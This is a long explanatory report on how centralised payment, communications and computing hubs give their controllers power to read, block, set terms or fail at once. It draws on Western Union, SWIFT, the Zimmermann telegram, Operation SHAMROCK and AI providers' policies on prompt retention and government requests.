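# Influence and control through centralised infrastructure in banking, communications and computing

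## What centralised infrastructure is and what power over it means

Centralised infrastructure is any payment system, communications network or computing service that many people can use only through one or very few organisations or installations. Banks in different countries arrange transfers through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between them but does not hold or move the money. Companies that rent computing over the internet mostly rent it from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Do the people who control such infrastructure have powers that nobody has over a distributed system, meaning one with many routes or operators that do not depend on one another?

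People use the word "centralised" for several different things, and a system can be centralised in one way and dispersed in another. Whether centralised infrastructure gives power to those who run it therefore depends on what exactly a few people or organisations control.

### Nodes, links and hubs

A network consists of nodes, which may be people, machines, banks or places, and links, the connections along which messages, money or data travel. Network researchers often call a node a hub when it has far more links than the others. However, a node can have many links and still carry very little that couldn't go another way. For questions of power, it is therefore better to define a hub as an organisation or installation through which a large share of a network's traffic, payments or computing must pass.

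The usual names for network shapes go back to Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who wanted a communications network that would still work after an enemy attack. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) describes three forms. In a centralised network, or star, every station has a single link, to a central node. Destroying that node cuts every station off from the others. A decentralised network is a set of stars connected in a larger star, with an extra link that closes a loop, so that "complete reliance upon a single point is not always required". A distributed network is a grid or mesh in which each station is linked to several neighbours and there is no centre.

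Baran scored a network by the percentage of its stations that survived an attack and stayed connected to the largest group of survivors. He simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, varying the number of links. When the grid had only about three times the minimum number of links needed to connect every station, almost all the surviving stations stayed connected even after very heavy attacks. Past a certain level of damage, though, the network quickly split into disconnected groups.

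All of this concerns what happens to a network when someone breaks parts of it, not who owns those parts. If one telephone company built Baran's grid, owned every switch, and could listen to or disconnect anyone it liked, the network would still be distributed in his sense.

### Design, ownership and jurisdiction

A definition that does include control comes from the engineers who write the internet's technical standards. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518), Nottingham calls a function of the internet centralised when one entity or a small group has the exclusive ability to "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" its operation or use. This is Nottingham's own view, not a consensus of the standards community. Nottingham sets aside two related problems: single points of failure, which engineers know how to fix by adding components, and a country's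 power over how the whole internet gets some function, which Nottingham finds equally worrying.

This definition identifies centralisation by the power that somebody has, so it makes the claim that centralisation gives its controller power true by definition. Defining centralisation by how a system is arranged avoids this circularity. A centralised system is then one whose users can reach one another, or a service, only through one hub or very few. This definition leaves open what the hub's controller can do to those users, which has to be found out by looking at cases.

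A system's technical design, ownership and jurisdiction can each be centralised independently. Technical design covers how many machines and routes the system has, and how many of them can fail before it stops. Ownership concerns how many organisations control those machines. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to give orders to a hub's owner, wherever the users are.

*Centralization is about Control, not Protocols* (Schulzrinne, 2021) gives an example of how a service can be technically distributed while control over it stays centralised. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a storage service called S3. If AWS rebuilt S3 as a distributed hash table, a design that spreads files over many machines with no central index, the service might survive faults better. But its customers would have no more say in how Amazon runs it, and no more competing offers to choose from.

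A system can be concentrated in one jurisdiction even when its design and ownership are decentralised. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives a hypothetical example in an essay that FEE republished. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in step, and in some blockchains the operators of those computers, known as miners, compete to add entries. Nobody owns the system and it has no central machine, but if 70% of the miners are in one country, that country's government can seize their equipment.

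*On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, 2024) examines who hosts the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 150 countries. Hosting is comparatively uncentralised in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet states, where the sites are spread across a fair number of companies. The number of companies suggests a healthy market, but many of them are Russian, so the Russian government can presumably put pressure on them.

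### Ten users and a hub

If ten users each have one link to a hub and no links to each other, any message between two of them passes through the hub. The ten users form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and the hub lies on the route between every pair.

A full mesh has no hub and links every user directly to every other. Each user is party to 9 of the 45 pairs and carries only its own traffic. If one user drops out, the other nine keep all 36 of their pairs, whereas losing the hub of the star disconnects every pair.

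The sociologist Linton Freeman put this kind of advantage into a formula. Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, argued that a node sitting on the paths between other nodes has a "potential for control" of their communication, and he measured it by a quantity called betweenness. For each pair of other nodes, take the fraction of the shortest routes between them that pass through the node in question, then add up the fractions over all pairs. In a network of $n$ nodes the highest possible score is

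$$\frac{n^2 - 3n + 2}{2}$$

and only the centre of a star reaches it. Ten users plus a hub make $n = 11$, which gives 45, as it should. Every node in the full mesh scores zero.

Suppose instead that the ten users have two hubs, and each user has a link to both. Every pair now has two equally short routes, so each hub scores half a point per pair, or 22.5 in total. Freeman reasonably treats this as a weaker potential for control, but the power to block weakens more than the power to read. If users pick a hub at random for each message, each hub will see about half of all messages and, over time, some of every pair's traffic. Neither hub can stop anyone from talking, because users can switch to the other. A hub can read some of a pair's messages if it is on any of their routes, but it can only cut the pair off if it is on all of them. If one company owns both hubs, or one state can give orders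 to both, that company or state is back to 45 out of 45.

The mesh needs far more links than the star: 45 rather than 10 for ten users, and 499,500 rather than 1,000 for a thousand. Large distributed networks therefore look more like Baran's grid, in which stations relay one another's messages. A station in the grid is a bit like one of the two hubs. It may be able to read what it relays, but if it refuses to relay, the traffic can usually go round it.

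### What market shares measure, and what they miss

Calculating betweenness requires a map of the routes, which is often hard to get for banking or computing. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) notes that even the internet has become harder to map, for technical reasons. People therefore tend to use concentration instead, which is the share of a market or of its capacity that the largest owners hold.

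The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Two economists arrived at it separately, as ProMarket (2024) recounts: Albert Hirschman used its square root in 1945 to study trade patterns, and Orris Herfindahl applied it to the American steel industry in a 1950 dissertation. To get the index, square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page works through a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent:

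30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. American competition authorities generally regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Squaring each firm's market share gives large firms disproportionate weight. By Schulzrinne's estimate, desktop search scores roughly 7,800, of which Google's 87% share contributes 7,569 (87²).

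The score that Akiwate and colleagues use for websites is the same index, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus a tiny constant. They derived it differently, by asking how much "work" it would take to rearrange a country's websites until each had its own provider. Thailand is the most centralised country in their data, with one company hosting 60% of the popular sites. That company alone contributes 3,600 points on the usual scale, twice the American threshold. Iran is the least centralised, with no provider hosting more than 14%, so its index can't exceed 1,400. Market shares don't show what the Iranian state can order all those providers to do.

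More seriously for this report, the index weighs firms by how much they sell and doesn't measure how many others depend on them. Suppose the four firms that score 2,600 in the earlier example all depend on a fifth company for one inexpensive part that nobody else makes. If the part belongs to a different market, the fifth company doesn't appear in the calculation. If a wider market definition includes it and its share is 1%, it adds one point. Yet if it stops delivering, all four firms stop too. Betweenness would identify the company immediately, provided the map included it.

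Before a browser will trust a website, a certificate authority has to vouch that the site is genuine. A certificate costs a website little or nothing, so an index of spending on web services would barely register the companies that issue them. But the popular browsers trust only a handful of certificate authorities, and nearly all of these are in the United States, as Akiwate and colleagues report. They used the same index to show that this layer of the web is far more centralised than hosting, so the index works well enough when applied to the right layer. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, makes the equivalent point about AI, that a customer may have several competing models to choose from, all of which run on the same cloud provider or on chips from the same supplier. He concludes that researchers should study the whole web of dependencies,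 from chips to cloud contracts to access to users, and not the market for models alone.

### Five mechanisms

Whoever controls a hub, or breaks it, can affect its users in five ways:

- Reading traffic: the controller can see what passes through the hub, or at least who is dealing with whom.
- Denying access: the controller can refuse to serve someone, who then loses everyone and everything on the far side of the hub.
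- Setting terms: the controller can decide the price, the permitted uses and the other conditions on which people get in.
- Common failure: one fault stops many users at once because they share a system.
- Capture: control of the hub passes to someone its builders did not intend, by intrusion, inside action, law or conquest.

A state can use a hub to read the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to deny others access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

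In the ten-user star, all five are available at the hub. The full mesh removes most of them. No user of the mesh can read, block or set conditions on a conversation between two others. Capture is also much harder, because an intruder has to take over nine of the ten users to listen in on every pair, whereas taking over the hub of the star gives access to all 45 pairs at once. The extra links don't protect against common failure, however. If all ten users run the same software, one bug can silence the whole mesh, and one security hole can make those nine intrusions nearly as easy as one. Buterin compares this to an aircraft with four engines from the same factory, where one rogue employee has put the same fault into each.

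Structural risk is risk that comes from how a system is arranged, and it remains even when no current controller wants to do harm. Intent is what a particular controller or attacker means to do with its power.

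## How networks come to depend on a few hubs

A hub gives power to whoever controls it, but the people who built the big hubs mostly wanted lower costs or a service that reached more people. Pursuing those aims can concentrate a network even if nobody plans it. Several forces can cause this, and not all of them lead to a single hub.

### Why the largest network keeps growing

Some of a network's costs stay the same however much people use it. A telegraph company has to put up its poles and wires before it can send one message. If these fixed costs are $F$, each message costs a further $c$, and the company carries $q$ messages, then

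$$\text{average cost} = \frac{F}{q} + c$$

Suppose a line costs $1 million a year to maintain and each message adds 10 cents. One company that carries a million messages a year has an average cost of $1.10 per message. If two companies each build a line and split the traffic equally, the average cost is $2.10. If one then gains more traffic than the other, its average cost falls below its rival's, and it can cut its price and take still more traffic. In a larger market, splitting the traffic raises the average cost much less. With 100 million messages, one company has an average cost of 11 cents and two have 12 cents each, so the market can support both.

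Other industries with expensive infrastructure consolidated too. Kshirsagar writes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railroad mileage by the early 1900s. By the 1940s Americans had come to regard electricity supply as a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several.

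A network effect exists when a service becomes more useful to each user as others join. Ten users on one network form 45 pairs who can talk to each other. If seven are on one network and three on another, and the networks don't exchange messages, only 21 + 3 = 24 pairs can talk. A newcomer with no other reason to prefer either network will join the larger one. The larger network loses this advantage if the two reliably carry each other's messages, because a user of either can then reach everyone.

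Network researchers have a simple model of how popular nodes become more popular, called preferential attachment. Newcomers arrive one at a time and each makes one link. The chance that a newcomer joins node $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of links that node $i$ already has. Say that A has links to B, C and D, which have no other links. The link counts are 3, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 6. The next newcomer therefore joins A with probability 3/6, or 50%, and B with probability 1/6, or about 17%. If this continues until there are 100 nodes, A will on average have about 18 links and B about 6, while the mean for all nodes is just under 2.

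Farrell and Newman offer preferential attachment, among other mechanisms, to explain why some nodes in global networks have far more connections than others. It explains that inequality, but not how one hub could end up with nearly all the links. By the time there are 100 nodes, the average chance that a newcomer picks node A has fallen from 50% to about 9%, and it keeps falling as the network grows. For one hub to dominate, newcomers have to choose it more often than its share of the links would predict, and falling average costs and network effects can lead them to do so.

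Switching costs, which are the money, time and function a user loses by moving to another provider, help to keep users where they are. Part of this loss comes from changing equipment and retraining staff, and that part is larger for users who have built their own systems around the network's technical standards. The rest depends on what other users do. If ten banks share an old messaging system and a better one appears, the first bank to move will have nobody to exchange messages with on the new system. It could keep both connections, but it would have to pay for both until the others followed, so all ten banks might stay on the old system even if they all prefer the new one.

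### Western Union

The American telegraph industry began with many competing companies. Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry* recounts that Samuel Morse and his partners failed to sell his patent to the government or raise money for a unified national system, so they sold the rights piecemeal to regional companies. Other companies entered using rival patents, and by 1851 there were 75 in total. Four of them competed between New York and Buffalo, where rates fell by more than half as new firms entered.

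Many of these lines lost money. Lindley's *Norvin Green and the Telegraph Consolidation Movement* follows Green, an owner who entered the business in 1853 and eventually became president of Western Union. Two companies had been competing for the traffic between Louisville and New Orleans. Neither covered its expenses, and by May 1850 one owed $90,000. They merged in 1853, and the new company, under Green, rebuilt its lines and began paying dividends within a year.

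Competitors on the same route merged because of fixed costs, since one company could run all the wires between two cities along one set of poles. But telegraph companies that didn't compete also merged. A message from Boston to St. Louis might pass over the lines of five firms, and if it got lost or garbled, none of them took responsibility. In 1853 a group of companies formed a confederation to agree on common practices, but its resolutions weren't binding, and it left out Western Union, which used a rival patent. Exchanging messages should have made the largest network less attractive, but the companies did it so badly that a single company had an advantage.

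In 1857 the six largest companies tried to divide up the country in an agreement known as the "Treaty of the Six Nations". Green had pushed for it and thought it made his territory safe. But the American Telegraph Company kept trying to take over the Atlantic coast, and Western Union's leaders wanted to control the whole industry. In January 1866 Green's company merged into American Telegraph. Western Union then took over the United States Telegraph Company, a recent entrant whose managers doubted its future, and by the middle of the year it had absorbed American Telegraph as well.

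Western Union now had over 90% of the telegraph market. Wolff's *The Telegraph Act of 1866* describes it as a monopoly on a scale unprecedented in the United States. Congress passed the Telegraph Act in response, but the act had limited aims.

The telegraph owners had wanted a monopoly, so Western Union's did not simply emerge. As early as 1848, one telegraph man wrote that the system would be most useful and profitable under unified management. The owners' goal was secure profit, though, and in Lindley's account Green judged each merger by what it would do for his stockholders.

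The average price of a message fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, but 30 to 40 cents of every dollar of Western Union's revenue was still profit, according to Nonnenmacher. The company seems to have had both lower costs and the power to charge well above them. Its most durable competitor, Postal Telegraph, never had more than about a fifth of the market in this period, and after a short rate war the two companies agreed on prices. No other telegraph company ever displaced Western Union, but the telephone did.

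### SWIFT

When a customer pays someone abroad, their bank instructs a partner bank in that country, known as a correspondent, to make the payment. The banks then adjust the accounts they hold with one another. In the 1960s, banks sent most of these instructions by telex, a network of machines that typed out messages at a distance. One cross-border transaction often took more than ten telex messages (Scott and Zachariadis, 2012, *Origins and Development of SWIFT, 1973–2009*). The messages had no fixed format, so clerks had to interpret them and retype the details.

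SWIFT replaced the free text with standard formats that a computer could process. A bank's terminal sent its message to one of a few computing centres, which passed it on to the receiving bank.

Schenk (2024), in *Moving Money*, uses the archives of commercial and central banks to dispute that MARTI, a private messaging system, led banks to create SWIFT. The usual story is that they were afraid of First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, which had developed MARTI and wanted other banks to adopt it. Scott and Zachariadis describe SWIFT as a European initiative to stop any one bank's private standard from becoming dominant. However, at least three plans for a shared network were under way in Europe in 1969. First National City had itself committed and paid to join SWIFT by 1973, and put MARTI into operation only in 1975.

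SWIFT's board minutes first mention competition from MARTI in April 1975. By then First National City was asking many of its correspondent banks to use MARTI's format or end the relationship, sometimes arguing that SWIFT was behind schedule. Schenk concludes that SWIFT's slow progress gave MARTI its opening, and that MARTI did not cause the slow progress.

The dates support Schenk's account. Scott and Zachariadis themselves trace the project to the late 1960s and report that 68 banks were sponsoring feasibility studies by 1971. The project was also not purely European, since the consortium of banks that produced the plan for SWIFT included Bank of America, as Ross and Schenk point out in *Banking Groups Redux*. Schenk accepts that the fear of depending on one American bank may still have brought in more members later.

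Network effects had already shaped the choice between the plans of 1969. The Belgian bank Société Générale de Banque had a system almost ready to link Brussels, London and New York. The consortium's plan was less advanced but included more countries, and the other banks, which saw no sense in running several systems, eventually backed it. In May 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative, and when it went live in 1977 it had 518 institutions in 22 countries, according to Swift's *Our story*.

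SWIFT made joining easier by keeping its messages compatible with telex, so a bank could prepare a message once and send it over whichever network the recipient had. Banks therefore kept using telex for years. As late as October 1985, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had moved only about 40% of its traffic to SWIFT. But some banks also began using SWIFT's formats for their internal messages, as Scott and Zachariadis report, and this made SWIFT harder to leave.

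A 1997 European Commission decision meant to limit SWIFT's market power increased the number of institutions that depended on it. SWIFT had refused to give the French postal service, La Poste, access to its network on the grounds that La Poste wasn't a traditional bank. The Commission found that SWIFT held a monopolistic position and had to open the network. More institutions joined, which made the network more useful to existing members and gave them less reason to leave. By 2016 SWIFT connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and by 2022 it carried close to 45 million messages a day.

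The banks had avoided depending on a competitor's private system by building a much larger hub. They own this hub and elect its board, so they have a say in its terms that MARTI's users wouldn't have had. But their ownership doesn't shield it from government power. The founders chose Brussels partly to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London and partly for its legal and tax advantages, and this choice put the headquarters under Belgian jurisdiction.

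### What a state needs before it can use a hub

Farrell and Newman argue that global networks of this kind "were not constructed as tools of statecraft". Businesses built them for efficiency and market power, which gave states a means of coercion they hadn't had to design. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had instead expected that there would be many hubs and that inequalities between countries would shrink as new links filled the gaps. SWIFT's history fits Farrell and Newman's account better.

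In their theory, a state can use a hub for influence or control only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over it. If the important hubs are spread over several states, those states have to cooperate. A state also needs domestic institutions that can use the hub, such as agencies with the right legal powers and political norms that permit them to act. Privacy law in the European Union, for example, restricts what data internet companies may collect or store, which makes it harder for European governments to use those companies for surveillance.

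The second condition explains why the United States can do different things with different networks. With its allies' agreement, it can obtain information from SWIFT and have others cut off from it. On the internet, it can obtain information from the companies that run the hubs without its allies' help, but Farrell and Newman argue that it lacks the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off. They fairly describe these two cases as a "plausibility probe", since the United States is the main actor in both and they provide little evidence about how other states with hubs behave.

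Law affects how a hub develops as well as who can give it orders once it exists. In *Constructing a global panopticon*, Heath (2025) uses the case of SWIFT to argue that law helps create the conditions in which a state can exploit a network, through herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics. In their ordinary sense, these terms suggest that law can drive users towards one network, close off the alternatives, make what users do readable to officials, and affect which state's orders apply.

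The 1997 decision on La Poste looks like a case of herding, even though the Commission was trying to restrain a monopoly. Similarly, in the early 1850s a federal court ruled that a rival telegraph infringed Morse's patent, and the companies using it merged with Morse companies across the country. Farrell and Newman's account of businesses pursuing efficiency is correct but incomplete, because courts and regulators also helped to decide how few networks were left.

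### The British cables

Some communications networks were tools of statecraft from the start. The All Red route was a chain of telegraph cables around the world that came ashore only on territory under British rule, which was coloured red on maps of the time. It was completed in 1902, when a government-funded cable across the Pacific joined Canada to Australia and New Zealand. One purpose of the route was to prevent foreign governments from having a station on it where they could read or stop the empire's messages.

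Britain's power over other countries' messages came from the cable network as a whole. According to the historian Nicholas Lambert, whom Farrell and Newman cite, Britain had a near monopoly of the communications that served international trade before the First World War and planned extensively to use it against its enemies' economies. Germany couldn't easily build an equal cable network and tried to develop wireless instead.

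Historians disagree about how far empire explains these cables. Daniel Headrick treats them as an instrument of imperial power. Dwayne Winseck and Robert Pike put more weight on international cartels, in which cable companies from different countries shared out markets. On Headrick's reading, Britain is an exception to Farrell and Newman's claim, because the state's interests shaped the network as it grew. If Winseck and Pike are right, much of the British network fits the claim quite well, because companies built it for profit and the government later planned to use it as a weapon. Either way, a foreign merchant whose telegrams went through a British station would have been equally exposed.

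## Reading what passes through a hub

A foreign merchant who sent a telegram through a British cable station gave the station both the message and the recipient's name. The clerks had to read the name to forward the telegram, and they could also read the message unless the merchant had written it in code.

Other hubs get their information in much the same way, from traffic they must keep at least partly readable to route it. The hub's owner can copy this traffic, a government can order the owner to hand over a copy or ask for one informally, and intruders can steal one, as they have from American phone carriers. Searching the copy may be harder than obtaining it if the hub carries a lot of traffic.

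The text of a message is its content. Records of who sent it, to whom and when are usually called metadata. Encryption ordinarily hides the content but leaves the metadata readable, because the hub still needs it. Metadata can be revealing on its own. If the merchant began to send a coded telegram to the same shipyard every day, a clerk could guess that he was buying a ship. With payments, content and metadata overlap, because a payment instruction mostly states who is paying whom and how much.

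### The Zimmermann telegram

Britain cut Germany's transatlantic cables at the start of the First World War. German diplomats then had to send telegrams to the Americas through neutral countries or over cables that crossed enemy territory, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Zimmermann Telegram* recounts.

One of Germany's routes ran through the American government, which let the Germans send encrypted messages inside its own diplomatic traffic. According to a review in The Washington Times (2012) of Thomas Boghardt's book on the Zimmermann telegram, officials in Berlin gave a message to the American ambassador, who sent it to the American legation in Copenhagen. From there it went through the embassy in London to the State Department in Washington, which passed it to the German ambassador. The Americans trusted the Germans and didn't know what the messages contained.

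British intelligence had been tapping the State Department's transatlantic cables since early in the war, according to *The Secret History of the Zimmermann Telegram*. The Admiralty's codebreakers, known as Room 40 after their office, read the American messages as well as the German ones.

On 16 January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used this route to propose an alliance with Mexico. The German minister in Mexico City had the telegram by 19 January. *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), by the British government's historians, reproduces Room 40's first, partial decryption. It already showed that Germany planned to begin unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February and wanted an alliance if America didn't stay neutral. It also included an instruction to the ambassador in Washington to forward the message to Mexico "by a safe route". The decryption had gaps and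 at least one mistake, which was that Germany expected a war with Japan, when Zimmermann wanted Japan to join the alliance.

The fully decrypted telegram included an offer to help Mexico recover the southwestern states it had lost to the United States in the 1840s. The American public learned of the proposal on 1 March 1917, according to the National WWI Museum and Memorial's *Zimmermann Telegram*.

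Access to the cables alone would have given Britain a scrambled text and the knowledge that Berlin was writing to Washington. Britain could read the message because the encryption was weak. In a lecture in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Friedman Zimmermann Transcript*, the American codebreaker William Friedman faulted Zimmermann for not making sure that his system could withstand codebreakers. The Germans later investigated the leak, wrongly decided that nobody had broken their codes, and blamed treason.

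Using a neutral country's network didn't help, because that network also ran through London. The diplomatic status of the American messages didn't help either, because the Americans couldn't object to a tap they didn't know about. Britain still needed people who could exploit the cables, and after the war it made Room 40 into a permanent organisation, now GCHQ, as the CIA's *The Zimmermann Telegram* explains. Farrell and Newman's second condition for using a hub, a domestic institution with the means to do it, held here too.

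### Operation SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, American censorship law gave military censors access to all international telegrams, and military intelligence received copies of the foreign ones it wanted. This arrangement was due to end with the war, but in August 1945 the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies to continue it. The fullest account of what followed is *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a report by the Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in the 1970s.

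Three companies, ITT, Western Union and RCA, carried most of the traffic, and the Army sought their cooperation over about four days. An ITT official "very definitely and finally refused". A Western Union vice president agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the plan illegal. The Army's men then went back to ITT and suggested that it wouldn't want to be the only company that didn't cooperate. ITT's president agreed on the same condition as Western Union, and RCA's president said he was willing but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

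The companies' lawyers had all advised them not to take part. The committee found no document in which the Attorney General gave the companies the assurances they wanted, but all three were handing over telegrams by early October. In December 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, assured ITT and RCA that they wouldn't face prosecution, but warned them that he couldn't bind his successors. The next year his office asked Congress to change the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment in a closed session, but not unanimously, and Forrestal's representative didn't want a debate on the Senate floor. The bill apparently went no further. The companies received assurances once more in 1949 and, as far as the investigating committee could find out, never asked again.

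RCA supplied paper tapes of all its international messages, and government staff sorted them by hand in an office on its premises. Western Union's employees picked out messages and microfilmed them, and a courier collected the film at about four in the morning. The National Security Agency (NSA) took over the programme when President Truman created the agency in 1952.

For years the government had far more telegrams than it could search. A former NSA official remembered receiving "literally miles and miles and miles of punched tape", and several witnesses thought the volume ruled out selecting messages by their content. In 1963, RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape. By 1964 NSA could electronically sort the telegrams it already received from RCA and pick out those of anyone on its "watch lists" of names. ITT, another of NSA's existing sources, switched to magnetic tape around 1965.

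NSA told the committee that SHAMROCK's original purpose was to obtain the encrypted telegrams of certain foreign targets. NSA's watch lists, to which other agencies contributed, had included Americans since the early 1960s, and from 1967 they also included people and groups in the antiwar and civil rights movements. In SHAMROCK's later years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies apparently believed throughout that NSA extracted only foreign traffic, and no official at any of them could remember asking about it. In 1968 a vice president of Western Union International discovered NSA's microfilm machine in his company's transmission room. A company official asked the courier what the basis for the arrangement was, and the courier didn't know.

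A smaller programme shows how much a hub can widen an ordinary investigation. In 1970 the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs wanted to hear drug deals made from public telephones in New York City. It decided that it couldn't legally tap the phones, so it asked NSA to monitor the international lines. Calls from all over the United States were switched through New York onto those lines, so monitoring them covered far more than tapping a few phone booths would have.

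SHAMROCK ended on 15 May 1975. NSA said that the telegrams were no longer a valuable source and that the risk of exposure had grown. Legal limits had done little to stop the programme. A 1934 law restricted what the companies could disclose, and the committee thought that NSA's own secret directives also seemed to rule out copying telegrams, but NSA read them as applying only to mail. No court ever considered the programme, because nobody outside knew of it. After it ended, the committee's investigation led Congress to tighten the law by passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as Democracy Now! recounts.

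Encrypting a telegram would have hidden its text from the sorting machines but not the names on it. Customers had no way of knowing that some companies shared more than others. RCA and ITT gave NSA almost everything, while Western Union International gave it the telegrams of foreign targets and all traffic to one country.

### The US Treasury and SWIFT

SWIFT's messages were easier to search because they used standard formats. SWIFT was also exposed to American law because it kept a full copy of its messages on each of two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States. It did this for the security of the data, according to a European Commission statement in *SWIFT en het American Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. As a result, when a bank in Madrid sent a payment instruction to a bank in Milan, a copy went to the United States.

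Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program and began serving SWIFT with subpoenas, which are binding orders to produce information. The Treasury took messages in bulk, put them in a separate store and searched it for suspects afterwards, rather than asking for the records of named suspects.

The press revealed the programme in June 2006 (EUbusiness, 2007). In September Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken European privacy rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*, neither the commission nor the Belgian government acted to stop the transfers, and the prime minister described SWIFT as caught between American and European law. SWIFT (2006) replied that it had acted legally, because the subpoenas on its American branch were mandatory and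 covered only a subset of its messages. In November Europe's data protection authorities jointly ruled against SWIFT too, according to Privacy International's *Europe's Privacy Commissioners rule against SWIFT*.

On 1 January 2010 SWIFT changed where it kept its data, replacing the identical servers with two processing zones, one in the European Union and one in the United States. American subpoenas could no longer reach everything, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU to keep getting European messages. The European Parliament rejected the first version but accepted a revised one in July 2010, and the agreement took effect on 1 August. Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking* reports that one of the Parliament's conditions was that Europol, the EU's police agency, should be able to block transfers.

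Moving the data therefore gave the EU a veto, which it used to obtain safeguards and a share of the results, and the searches continued. Under the agreement, European authorities can ask the Treasury to run searches for them, and they have done so more and more often. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report* (2022) counts 15 requests in the first six months and 508 in the three years to November 2021.

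Those 508 requests produced 47,845 leads, about 94 per request, and 202 of the searches found nothing. The Treasury volunteered another 10,884 leads. In the previous review period, which was a month shorter, 402 requests had produced 70,439 leads, about 175 per request. The programme contributed to investigations of terrorist attacks in Stockholm, Barcelona, Turku and Vienna, among others, and the European Commission considers it a "key and efficient instrument".

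The searches are probably useful, but these reviews are weak evidence of how useful. The Treasury supplied many of the examples, some of them classified, and had little reason to pick failures. The reviewers asked for a random sample of searches, but this was to check that the Treasury was following the rules. The number of leads doesn't show how many of them mattered to an investigation, let alone what investigators would have found by asking individual banks.

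Encryption wouldn't have changed much here. A bank can encrypt its connection to SWIFT to keep out someone who taps the line, but SWIFT held the messages in a form it could hand over.

### What an AI provider can see

A user's prompt to an AI model goes to the provider's computers to be answered, not to be passed on to someone else. Those computers need the content as well as the metadata, because the model has to process the words of the prompt to answer it. Encrypting the connection keeps other people from reading the prompt, but not the provider. The user's privacy depends on how long the provider stores the prompt and who can look at it in that time.

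OpenAI promises "zero data retention" to eligible business customers of its programming interface, meaning that it won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). It makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for staff to review because the law requires companies to report such material.

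Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required prompts and responses to be kept for at least 30 days. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic explains that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic also says that it has never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission. The safety reason is plausible, and OpenAI describes the same problem. It is also a reason to keep everyone's prompts, including those of the great majority who do nothing wrong, because Anthropic can't know in advance which exchanges will form a pattern.

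Customers couldn't avoid the rule by using the model through another company. AWS's *Data retention* shows, for example, that Amazon's cloud customers could use Fable 5 only if they let Amazon retain their data and share it with the model's provider.

OpenAI responded in August 2026 with a different design, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across exchanges, and OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the content. Anthropic soon announced a similar design in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account and alerts go to the customer's staff.

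CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes Anthropic's change, less than three months after the rule began, to pushback from businesses. The headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention was still the default in November 2026, when the rule covered six models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Zero retention was a temporary option for eligible customers, and Anthropic could withdraw it. In both companies' designs, the provider's software still reads every prompt as it arrives. The designs restrict which people can see the content later, and customers mostly have to trust the companies' claims about how well those restrictions work.

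Governments can demand whatever data a provider has kept. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), American authorities need a subpoena, court order or similar document to get account records, and a warrant to get the content of chats. They can also have OpenAI preserve a user's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they obtain the paperwork. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with an Irish subsidiary, so foreign governments seeking their data normally have to go through Irish legal channels. OpenAI notifies users before handing over their data unless the law forbids it or the case is exceptional, such as an emergency. Under its guidance on civil cases (OpenAI, 2026), people who are suing someone can also seek chat data with a valid subpoena.

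These demands are increasing quickly. OpenAI received 57 government requests for account records and 13 for content in the second half of 2024, and 620 and 146 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic reported only 20 requests for account records and 2 for content in the second half of 2025. More users would also bring more requests, so the growth doesn't by itself show that governments are relying on chats more.

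OpenAI requires each request to identify the accounts it concerns. This makes the process much narrower than SHAMROCK, in which the government took nearly everything that two of the companies carried, or the Treasury's programme, in which it took SWIFT messages in bulk. National security orders are harder to judge from outside because American companies may publish the number they receive only in broad bands. For 2024, Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 orders, covering between 0 and 99 accounts.

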